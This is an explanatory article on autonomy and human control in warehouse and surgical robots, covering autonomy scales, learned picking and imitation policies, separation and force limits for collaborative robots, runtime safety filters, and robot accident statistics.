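# Autonomy and Control in Robots: Ethical Issues from Warehouses to Surgery

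## What autonomy and control mean in a robot

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. The international standard ISO 8373:2021, quoted in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" for moving about, handling objects or positioning them. That degree varies widely. Many factory arms repeat a fixed script with hardly any sensing, while other robots use camera images to choose their movements, often with software that engineers fitted to data instead of writing it line by line. The ethical questions about robots in warehouses and hospitals largely concern control: who directs the machine, who can stop it, and who is accountable when it causes harm.

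A warehouse robot and a surgical robot illustrate these questions. In the warehouse, a robotic arm with a camera and a suction gripper lifts items out of a bin and places them in a customer's order. Workers at neighbouring stations deal with items that the arm drops or cannot grip. In the operating theatre, a robot removes a gallbladder through small incisions. The operation involves closing the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder with clips, cutting them, and freeing the organ from the liver. Its best-known hazard is mistaking the main bile duct, which lies close by, for the duct to be cut. Cutting the main duct injures the patient badly and may require a second operation to repair, whereas a warehouse worker can pick up a dropped item.

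### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers use robot autonomy to mean the degree to which a robot performs a task without human direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* calls this the weaker, more technical notion and describes it as relative as well as gradual, since a system is autonomous with respect to some particular human control. A warehouse picking arm, for example, may be autonomous with respect to joystick control but still depend entirely on the warehouse's ordering system to determine which item it fetches.

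Philosophers usually use "autonomy" in a stronger sense, to mean roughly the capacity to weigh reasons and to act on aims that one has made one's own. They treat this capacity as the basis of personhood and responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, responsibility implies autonomy but not the reverse, so a machine can have a good deal of technical autonomy without being capable of bearing responsibility. In the operating theatre, the patient and the surgeon have autonomy in the philosopher's sense, while the robot has only the engineer's kind, however much of the operation it performs.

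Confusing technical autonomy with moral agency can lead to two mistakes. Someone who hears that an "autonomous" robot clipped the wrong duct may conclude that the robot is to blame, and stop looking at the people who built it, bought it or started it. It is also a mistake to treat a robot's autonomy as purely technical because the robot is no moral agent. Technical autonomy changes who is in control and who can fairly answer for the result, so the encyclopedia treats it as a question of power between people.

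### The control loop and how people share it

Most robots that respond to their surroundings run a loop with four steps. The picking arm's camera photographs the bin (sensing). Software separates the items in the image and estimates where the gripper could hold each one (interpreting). The software then selects an item, a grip and a path (deciding), and motors move the arm (acting). A pressure sensor detects whether the gripper is holding the item, and the loop starts again. "Deciding" here means only that the software selects one action among several. The gallbladder operation has the same steps. A camera inside the abdomen supplies the image, and a person or machine identifies the duct, chooses where the clip should go, and places it.

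A scripted factory arm may run all night without human direction, but it selects none of its movements because an engineer set them all in advance. It also can't adapt to changes, an ability that *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America* (Langman, Capicotto and colleagues, 2021) counts as part of autonomy. A robot's independence therefore depends on which steps of the loop the machine performs and which a person performs.

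In teleoperation, a person directs the robot's movements through a console or controller. Sheridan (1989) described it as extending human sensing and handling through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators, and listed surgery and warehousing among its uses. If a remote worker teleoperates the picking arm, the camera still does the sensing and the motors still move the arm, but the worker recognises the item, chooses the grip and steers.

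In supervisory control, the robot operates by itself while a person watches and can intervene. One worker might oversee several picking arms and step in when an arm fails twice to lift the same item. The person and the robot can also share a task, as when the worker marks a point on the image and the arm computes how to reach it. When they trade control instead, one hands the whole task to the other for a time.

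Supervisory control can give a human more or less say over what a robot does. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) distinguishes management by consent from management by exemption in uncrewed vehicles. In the first, the system proposes a decision and waits for the operator's approval. In the second, the system begins to carry out the decision, and the operator can override it. The difference matters for the picking arm because an arm that makes ten picks a minute has only six seconds for each. Under management by consent, the arm would stand idle until the worker approved each grip, and the warehouse would lose much of the benefit it bought the arm for. Management by exemption keeps the arm moving, but a worker who looks away for a minute lets ten decisions go unchecked.

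With full autonomy, the arm would perform every step for every item, including recovery from failed grips, with nobody watching. People would still choose the stock, set the targets, repair the gripper and decide whether the arm runs. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, told the forum behind the National Academy of Engineering volume that "there is no such thing as pure autonomy" because every system is part of a larger one.

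### Scales of autonomy

The oldest influential scale of autonomy appears in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. It arranges the division of work between person and computer in ten levels. In the wording that later authors usually repeat, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 the computer acts on its own. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only when programmed to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

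A robot at level 6 proceeds if the supervisor does nothing, instead of stopping as it would at level 5. When the robot is about to place a clip on a bile duct, this may be the most important fact about how it is supervised.

The ten levels mostly describe the selection of an action. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can place new coordination demands on the operator. Their model has four functions, which correspond closely to the steps of the loop: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range separately from fully manual to fully automatic.

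Two gallbladder robots might both fall near the middle of a single autonomy scale even though they automate different parts of the surgery. One colours the duct on the surgeon's screen but leaves every movement to the surgeon, so analysis is highly automated and execution hardly at all. This robot can mislead the surgeon about what to cut. The other automates mainly execution, placing a clip by itself at a spot the surgeon has marked, and can slip while doing so.

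Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, another researcher in the debate over levels of automation, agree with him that models like these, built on human information processing, may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. A chart of functions shows how designers divided the work, but researchers have to observe the person at the console to learn whether they notice a failing grip or a misplaced clip.

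Surgery has its own scale, proposed by Yang and colleagues, with six levels from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* notes that no system has yet reached level 5. In the table below, the middle column follows the definitions of levels 1 to 5 in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, and the right-hand column applies them to gallbladder surgery.

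| Level | Division of work | Removing a gallbladder |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon does everything | The surgeon works with hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | The robot improves dexterity; the surgeon keeps complete control | The surgeon moves each instrument from a console |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot executes specific subtasks under supervision | The robot places a clip where the surgeon has marked the duct |
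| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot performs entire tasks; the surgeon oversees and can intervene | The robot works out how to clip and cut the duct, and does so while the surgeon watches |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot completes whole procedures with minimal intervention | The robot removes the organ; the surgeon seldom steps in |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot operates without human involvement | No surgeon takes part |

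*Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* sorts the lower levels more exactly, by who generates, selects, executes and monitors each manoeuvre. At level 1, which includes most surgical robots cleared for the US market, the surgeon does all four. At level 2 the robot can tie a knot or drill bone once the surgeon has supplied every parameter, but it cannot plan or adapt. Level 3 is the first level at which the robot can adapt.

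### What a single number hides

Authors who use the surgical scale do not always place similar acts at the same level. *Surgery 4.0* assigns level 4 to orthopaedic robots that mill bone for an implant under supervision, after the surgeon has validated a plan and matched it to the patient's anatomy. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns level 2 to a close dental counterpart, in which a robot prepares the jawbone for an implant according to a preoperative plan and under continuous supervision. The ratings probably differ because they emphasise different facts. No hand guides the tool while it cuts, which suggests high autonomy, but the robot follows a plan the clinician settled beforehand, which suggests low autonomy. A reader given only the level could not tell which of these facts led to it.

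Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, propose to report four dimensions of clinical autonomy separately:

- what the robot can sense, plan or execute;
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain;
- how far the workflow can proceed without continuous human input;
- who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable.

One level 2 robot clips where the surgeon has marked the duct. Another clips where its software suggested and the surgeon agreed. The two robots differ only on the second dimension, but that difference matters for the risk of cutting the wrong duct. The surgeon using the first robot has to find the duct, while the surgeon using the second has to catch any error in the software's suggestion, which is a different and perhaps harder task.

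Wu and colleagues also sort systems into four levels: low, assistant, task-based and high. Their examples of high autonomy are structured patient intake and long-term companion monitoring, in which software carries out many steps and people review the exceptions. A robot that sutures by itself counts only as task-based. A high level is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. Wu and colleagues stress that the same technical capability carries different risks depending on how invasive the task is, how vulnerable the patient is, how urgent the work is and whether a person could take over in time. Instead of fixed cutoffs for all of medicine, they recommend rating each task or module by measures suited to it, such as how often people intervene or how often the robot makes a safety stop.

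There is still a case for a single number, because hospital buyers and regulators need a label to sort products by, and one rank is easier to compare than four separate descriptions. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* rates perception, planning, execution and workflow management separately. Where the ratings differ, it assigns the system the highest level of execution that clinicians have delegated to it. This rule is cautious, since a robot that executes with high autonomy gets a high level even if it cannot plan. But the final number again hides the pattern that the separate ratings showed, so it is useful only if the ratings are reported with it.

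### Four kinds of control

Human authority, the last of Wu and colleagues' dimensions, includes several powers that different people may hold. Most of these powers are forms of decision authority, the recognised right to settle a question.

The first step is setting the goal. In the warehouse, managers and their ordering software determine what the arm picks and how fast. The worker at the next station usually has no say in this, although the arm's speed affects how fast the worker works. In the gallbladder operation, the surgeon recommends surgery and the patient consents to it. The surgical scale does not measure whether the patient had a real choice.

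Approving the plan means accepting or rejecting a course of action before it starts. A surgeon might do this at each step, by confirming the position of every clip, or only once, by approving the whole operation in advance. With a single approval, the surgeon has to foresee what the robot may encounter inside the abdomen.

A person can intervene while a robot is acting by slowing it, correcting it, stopping it or taking over, and some of these are harder than others. The worker beside the picking arm can press a stop button and walk away, but a surgeon who stops a robot halfway through a cut has to finish the cut. The console's handles may no longer line up with the instruments, so the system has to realign them before the surgeon can safely take over. In a design rule that Langman and colleagues reproduce, the roboticists Murphy and Woods say that a robot should have enough autonomy to protect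 itself only as long as that protection allows a smooth transfer of control.

Answering afterwards means explaining what happened, accepting blame where it is due and making repairs. It cannot undo the cut, but it is still a kind of control because people who expect to answer for a robot have a reason to set its limits carefully beforehand. It is also the kind a person can most easily have without the others. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Ito gave the National Academy of Engineering forum the example of a driver who supervises a self-driving car on a road too boring to hold anyone's attention, and who is still responsible if it crashes. Ethicists of autonomous vehicles call that position the "moral crumple zone", after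 the part of a car that deforms to absorb a collision. A surgeon could be in the same position if the hospital's rules name her as the person in charge of a robot whose cut she had no time to stop.

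## How learned behaviour weakens the designer's control

A robot's designer does much of the work of setting its limits in advance. This is harder when a robot arm runs on a learned policy, meaning a rule, fitted to data, that turns sensor readings into actions. The designer chooses the examples, the measure of success and the tests, but a fitting procedure produces the rule, so nobody has decided beforehand what the arm will do with a particular crumpled parcel.

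### How a warehouse arm gets a learned policy

Amazon has published detailed accounts of its Robin arms, which use suction cups to lift packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and set them on small mobile robots. For each pile, the software proposes many possible picks but has time to check only some of them, so the order in which it checks them matters. Engineers at first ranked the picks by rules of thumb, such as preferring large packages, packages on top of the pile and grips near a package's centre. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, report that such rules can work in ordinary scenes but fail in complicated ones, and that adding rules for the exceptions quickly becomes unmanageable.

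The team instead collected about 395,000 picks from hundreds of work stations, each with camera images and a record of whether the pick succeeded. Failures were rare, so the team over-represented them until they made up about 15% of the set. It then trained a model to predict a pick's chance of success from features such as the height of the package and the number of suction cups in use. In the warehouse, the software ranks the candidate picks by this prediction and checks them for collisions in that order, and the arm carries out the first one that passes. Every outcome can be used in the next round of training, and the team found that retraining on more recent picks improved the model. Later that year, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that the fleet handled up to 6 million packages a day.

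The learned part of Robin is fairly small, since it ranks picks and leaves the collision check to other software. The team also chose a shallow model built from decision trees, which let them see the features that mattered most to the prediction. They criticised some black-box alternatives as hard to interpret and improve. Even so, they no longer decided by rule which package the arm would lift next.

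In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to adjust each proposed pick so that an earlier learned model would predict a higher chance of success. They compared the new method with the old one over a million picks each, in test stations that resemble Amazon's operations. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, or about 4,300 fewer per million. Picks that lifted several packages at once rose from 0.84% to 0.89%, or about 500 more per million. The team suspects that better grips also made it easier to lift a neighbouring package by accident. No engineer chose this increase, but the earlier model had learned to predict only missed picks, so the second model was not trained to avoid lifting extra packages. The missed-pick rate also gives equal weight to packages that slip back onto the belt, where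 the arm can try again, and packages that land on the floor, where a worker has to deal with them.

### Demonstrations and trial and error

Robin's models judge or adjust picks that other software proposes, but many newer robots learn the movements themselves. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, often by teleoperating the robot, and training fits a policy that reproduces the person's action in each recorded situation. The surgical robot SRT-H, which clips and cuts the duct and artery of pig gallbladders, learned this way. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. QT-Opt, an early large system of this kind, learned to grasp from over 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*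 (2026). A warehouse can tolerate the failed grasps this involves, but no hospital could let a robot practise on patients like that.

A robot that learns by imitation takes its standard of good performance from its demonstrators, along with any bad habits they have. With reinforcement learning, the designer has to express that standard in the reward. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso with a very simple reward. The robot loses one point at each time step and receives a large penalty for a failed attempt, as judged by human raters. This reward favours quick success but gives no weight to anything the raters overlook, such as wear on the espresso machine.

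### Why small errors compound

The demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrators encountered. An arm might grip a box slightly off-centre, so that the box tilts. If no demonstrator held a box at that angle, the policy has no similar example to imitate, and its next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound how much worse than the expert a learned policy can perform. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in the situations that the expert meets, let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, and let each step carry a penalty of at most 1. The policy's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most $\epsilon T^2$. Roughly, the policy has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake at each of the $T$ steps, and after that mistake it may go wrong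 at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10, equivalent to ten completely failed steps. If errors did not compound, it would be $\epsilon T$, or 0.1.

This is a worst case, but still a meaningful one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes made by a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. With the same figures, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

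Later theoretical results differ on whether errors grow with the length of a task. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a longer task need not worsen performance if training minimises a suitable measure of error. Their result suits choices from a fixed set, such as the next word in a text, but a robot's joints move continuously. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when disturbances die out by themselves, if the policy is a smooth function of the current situation with at most simple random noise added.

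Engineers can work around this result by collecting demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations, or by using policies that generate movements through a more complex random process. They can also use action chunking, in which the robot executes several actions in a row before it computes the next ones. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and broader data because changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove the exponential growth. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four or eight actions improved the results. However, the robot doesn't adjust to new camera images during a chunk. If small disturbances grow by themselves, as when someone balances a pole on a fingertip, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

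### Learning from corrections

Another remedy is to collect expert advice on the situations that the robot's own mistakes produce. Ross and colleagues called their method DAgger, for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a first policy on demonstrations and let it run. An expert then says what she would have done in each situation the robot reached. The engineers add her answers to the data, retrain on all of it and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the data include tilted boxes and how to straighten them.

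If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can repair any mistake within a step or two, $u$ is small. With $u = 2$, the bound in the earlier example is 0.2 instead of 10. When she cannot repair the mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. Training on corrections therefore offers its best guarantee for mistakes that people can easily undo. A worker can quickly straighten a tilted box, but a surgeon who takes over after the robot has cut the main bile duct can't restore the patient to her previous condition.

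In experiments by Amin and colleagues, an expert operator watched some of the robot's attempts and took over when something went wrong. The researchers warn that interventions disrupt the robot's work, that even experts intervene inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. They used corrections mainly to address large mistakes and relied on trial and error for refinement. They also labelled every correction as a good action during training, assuming the operator was right. Operators therefore help shape the policy, although someone investigating an accident may never learn who they were.

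### How well robot models cope with the unfamiliar

The most ambitious learned policies of 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models. Engineers start with a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot recordings, until it can turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model for household robots. In the first training phase, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including web images and other kinds of robot.

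They then tried the robot in three homes that were not in the training data, where it consistently managed tasks such as putting dishes in the sink. In a separate experiment in mock homes, they varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes, which is good evidence that skills can carry over to new places. New kinds of object were harder, and performance on them improved more slowly as the number of locations grew. The real-home tests had only ten trials per task, too few to reveal rare failures.

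Other tests found larger drops. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), an earlier model from the same family succeeded in about 72% of attempts at four household tasks on real robots, but its success rate fell by 13 or 14 percentage points with unfamiliar objects. ACT, an imitation policy of a different type, fell from 48% to 5%, and two other vision-language-action models fell from about 13% to 6 or 7%. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports uneven results for $\pi_{0.5}$ itself. On tasks from its training, it always took the meat off the grill but never managed to place the cups, and on unfamiliar tasks its success rate averaged 24%. Models also often fail to reach a destination in unfamiliar surroundings. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports success rates of 57.5% and 59.6% on two navigation benchmarks.

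Such drops can happen when a policy fits its training data using a rule the designer never intended. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained on camera images alone, without the written instructions. It fitted the training data nearly as well as a model that had both, probably because details such as lighting or background often revealed which action came next. It almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked different. An engineer who had checked only the fit to the training data would have had little warning of this failure.

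A maker can train a dependable policy for a task it has chosen and practised. Amin and colleagues report that, after training on their own attempts, their robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry, and one made espresso for 13 hours straight. These results don't measure how well a policy would handle later changes, such as new packaging in a warehouse.

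### Frozen, updated and continually learning robots

A test result describes one version of a policy under the conditions of the test, so its worth depends on what changes afterwards.

A frozen model does not change once the robot is in use. The maker knows how this exact version performed before release, and those results remain good evidence as long as the robot meets similar situations. They may still be weak evidence about rare harms. If a failure never occurs in a million independent trials, an engineer can be 95% confident only that it happens fewer than about three times per million. At 5 million packages a day, there could still be up to about 15 such failures daily.

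The surroundings of a frozen model can change too. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that packs goods into fabric shelves. A single warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time. A manager who adds a product line can therefore give a robot with a frozen model items outside the range it was tested on, without touching its software. The manager, perhaps without realising its importance, has then made a change that was not part of the maker's decision to release the policy.

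Many makers instead collect data from their robots, train a new version and install it across the fleet. The earlier test results apply only to the old version, so the maker has to run the tests again. Retraining can also make a robot perform worse at first. When Amin and colleagues retrained their box-assembly robot, the number of boxes it completed per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. They start every round from the same general-purpose model because this helped prevent the policy from drifting. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes the same practice for a humanoid shop robot. Each new version is then trained afresh on more data, and a change in one behaviour may change others.

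The maker usually decides on such an update. The people next to the arm may find out only when it starts to move differently, and what they have learned about its movements may no longer be true. One faulty update can also reach many machines at once. Amazon operates over a million robots of all kinds and expects to more than double its number of robotic arms this year, according to Infobae.

Continual learning goes further, since the policy changes on site from data that the robot gathers in use. Two arms can leave the factory identical and behave differently a month later. European machinery law calls this "self-evolving behaviour". At release the maker knows the starting version and the procedure for changing it, but can rely on its tests only for the starting version. Someone decided to allow changes, but nobody decides on each one, and local workers influence them through the goods they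 supply and the corrections they make. Amin and colleagues retrain in batches and leave real-time updating to future work. A maker could require every changed version to pass a fixed set of tests before the arm uses it, but this would amount to a periodic update for a single site.

### Whether other complex machines are any different

The designer of a learned policy chooses its data and objectives but not its individual acts. Makers of other complex machines might reply that they don't choose individual acts either. No car engineer decides on a particular skid, and hand-written software also does things nobody foresaw. The stow robot described by Hudson and colleagues clamps every item with a force of 80 newtons, which an engineer chose and which can still damage light boxes.

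The reply is right about foresight, but control also includes the ability to correct faults. An engineer who hears about crushed boxes knows which number to lower and can work out what else depends on it. If she hears about double picks, there is no such number to change, but she can add examples of them to the training data, retrain, and then test whether some other failure has become more common. She may also find it hard to say exactly what was defective, because nobody wrote down the correct action for each pile of packages.

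Designers have less control over learned behaviour, but they still have some. Robin's decision trees give its engineers some insight into their model, and makers can make specific faults rarer with more training. Amin and colleagues took a robot that often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, gave it two rounds of 600 practice attempts, and raised its success rate to 97%, which made the mistake rare but did not rule it out. That is good enough for folding shirts or handling parcels, but a hospital would need to know how rarely a surgical robot would clip the wrong duct, and it could hardly run a million operations to find out.

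Weaker control over individual acts does not excuse the designer, though some philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to answer but nobody fairly can. People still decide which failures count in training, how much testing is enough, when to install an update and whether to check the policy's output before it reaches the motors. Robin checks a pick for collisions before the arm carries it out. The household robot built by Black and colleagues passes the model's target positions to simple motor controllers, with no added collision detection.

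## Safety limits built into the machine

Makers can set limits that apply whatever commands the learned policy outputs. The simplest is a fence around the picking arm. Others include a button that cuts power to the motors, a sensor that slows the arm when a worker comes near, and software that changes a command before it reaches the motors. Many of these are safety functions, meaning that their failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The main advantage of these limits is that engineers can test them without predicting what the policy will do.

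### Keeping a safe distance

Traditional industrial robots work in cages, and opening the gate stops the robot. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), factories usually surround the robot's workspace with a light curtain, a set of light beams, and stop the robot as soon as someone crosses it. An emergency stop depends on human supervision, because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

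Speed and separation monitoring makes the robot's speed depend on how close people are. In the common arrangement that *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, the robot runs at full speed while people are far away, slows down when they enter a middle zone, and stops when they enter an inner one. The inner zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop before anyone can reach it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula for this distance from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

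$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes, $S_r$ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. The other terms are margins. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

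Suppose a worker walks towards the picking arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed the specification assumes when no sensor measures her actual speed. The arm is moving towards her at 1 m/s. It needs 0.1 s to react, then 0.3 s and 0.15 m to brake, and the margins add up to 0.2 m. She covers 0.64 m in the 0.4 s before the arm stops, and the arm covers 0.1 m before it begins to brake. The required distance is therefore 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m.

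More than half of this distance comes from the worker's own movement, so a robot that stops sooner needs much less space. If the arm moved faster, at 2 m/s, and braked at the same rate, it would need 0.6 s and 0.6 m to brake, and the required distance would rise to 2.12 m. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 m, before sensor margins, for an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 0.1 s. That figure looks too low, because it assumes a braking distance of 0.05 m, whereas an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 0.25 m.

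*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots. It reports that the 2025 edition moved the separation formulas from ISO/TS 15066, where they were guidance, into a binding annex. The annex is for integrators, the companies that build a robot into a particular workplace. An integrator still has to measure the reaction time and braking distance of the actual robot, and the accuracy of the result depends on those measurements.

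### Limiting the force of contact

A worker who hands parts to a robot cannot stay a metre away from it. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a limit on the energy that reaches the body becomes a limit on speed. Engineers treat each region of the body as a spring with stiffness $k$ and a maximum permitted force $F_{max}$. Such a spring absorbs an energy of $F_{max}^2/2k$ before the force exceeds the limit. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass $m_r$ and the body region has an effective mass $m_h$, the highest permitted speed is

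$$v_{max} = F_{max}\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}\right)}$$

A heavier arm therefore has to move more slowly, and halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed.

The 2025 standard lists pressure and force limits for 29 body regions, taken from tables of pain thresholds in the earlier specification. Hartmann and colleagues note that these tables are formally informative, although the binding text requires integrators to measure the forces and refers them to the tables. The limits distinguish a blow that knocks a hand aside from contact that traps the hand against a table.

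Sharp tools make collisions more dangerous because they concentrate force on a small area. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center tested collisions with tools such as knives and screwdrivers on lamb tissue and artificial skin. When the robot had no active collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into the soft tissue. The same arm can therefore be acceptable with a suction cup but dangerous with a blade. Partly for this reason, the 2025 standard drops the term "collaborative robot" and calls for integrators to assess the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task. Surgical robots need different limits because their job is to cut tissue, and ISO 10218 excludes medical robots.

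### Software that corrects commands

A runtime monitor is software that checks the robot's commands or movements against a rule while the robot works. Robin's collision check is a simple example. Other monitors change an unsafe command instead of rejecting it. Many of these use a control barrier function, a mathematical measure of the remaining safety margin.

Let $h$ be positive while the robot is clear of every obstacle and zero when it touches one. The software allows a command only if

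$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is a function that grows with $h$ and equals zero at contact. In plain words, the robot may use up its margin, but more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. If $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\alpha(h)$ is $2h$ per second, the arm may approach at 20 cm/s from 10 cm away, at 2 cm/s from 1 cm away, and not at all once it touches the wall. When the policy's command breaks the condition, the software substitutes the closest command that satisfies it, so the robot can often carry on with its task.

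The condition is harder to satisfy when the person is moving. If someone 10 cm away approaches at 1.6 m/s, the arm in this example has to retreat at 1.4 m/s. If the arm cannot move that fast, or has a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition.

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) applied such a filter to $\pi_{0.5}$, the model behind the household robot that ran without added collision detection. Their software uses depth cameras to map the occupied space and calculates the margin from this map. It then enforces the condition at many points on the arm and on any object the arm is holding. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2% without retraining, and it also raised the task success rate. The team also ran the filter on a real arm while people and objects moved through its workspace.

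The filter comes with a mathematical guarantee against collisions, yet the robot collided in nearly 9% of the simulated trials. The guarantee depends on the cameras not underestimating the size of an obstacle, the motors following the commanded speeds closely, and any held object staying fixed in the grip and within its assumed outline. Presumably at least one of these conditions was not met in the trials with collisions.

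### How the limits fail

A sensor may not detect a person. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes the first known American death, at a car plant in 1979. A robot arm that retrieved parts struck and killed a worker, then kept working for another 30 minutes before anyone found the body. Modern robots have far better sensors, but these still have blind spots. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a laser scanner that scans only one horizontal plane. It can miss a hand that reaches in above that plane, unless the integrator has allowed for this in the safety margins.

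*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports that employers sent to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The study recommends guards and sensors that can detect individual extremities.

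A limit can also fail because it is based on a wrong model of the person's body or the robot's. The separation distance assumes that people walk. In the earlier example, someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m before the arm stopped, which is more than the protective distance of 1.09 m. The robot's reach also grows when its arm picks up a long box, and a filter that accounts only for the arm won't stop the box from hitting somebody.

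People may also weaken a limit to make the robot faster. A robot that often slows down handles fewer packages, so a manager under pressure has a motive to shrink a safety zone or raise a speed limit. The 2025 standard requires integrators to protect safety settings against unauthorised changes and to use checksums, which reveal whether a setting has changed. It also requires protection against hackers, who could switch off a safety function remotely. These measures do little to prevent bad decisions by people with authorised access.

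### What the accident records show

Layne searched the descriptions in the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the matching cases. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power, and in 24 someone was doing maintenance on the robot, such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Many safeguards depend on people staying outside the robot's space, but maintenance workers have to enter it. Their main protection is to shut off the power and lock the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. In several of the cases Layne describes, nobody had done this.

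Even the number of deaths is uncertain. EHS Today reported an earlier count by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The two counts may have used different definitions of "robot", since Layne points out that the term has no unambiguous definition.

Injuries are much more common. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Ohio's public insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Three reviewers read each possible case, and they identified 1,076 claims related to robots. About 85% were for medical care only, with at most seven days off work. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58% of the claims, and overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, for 21%.

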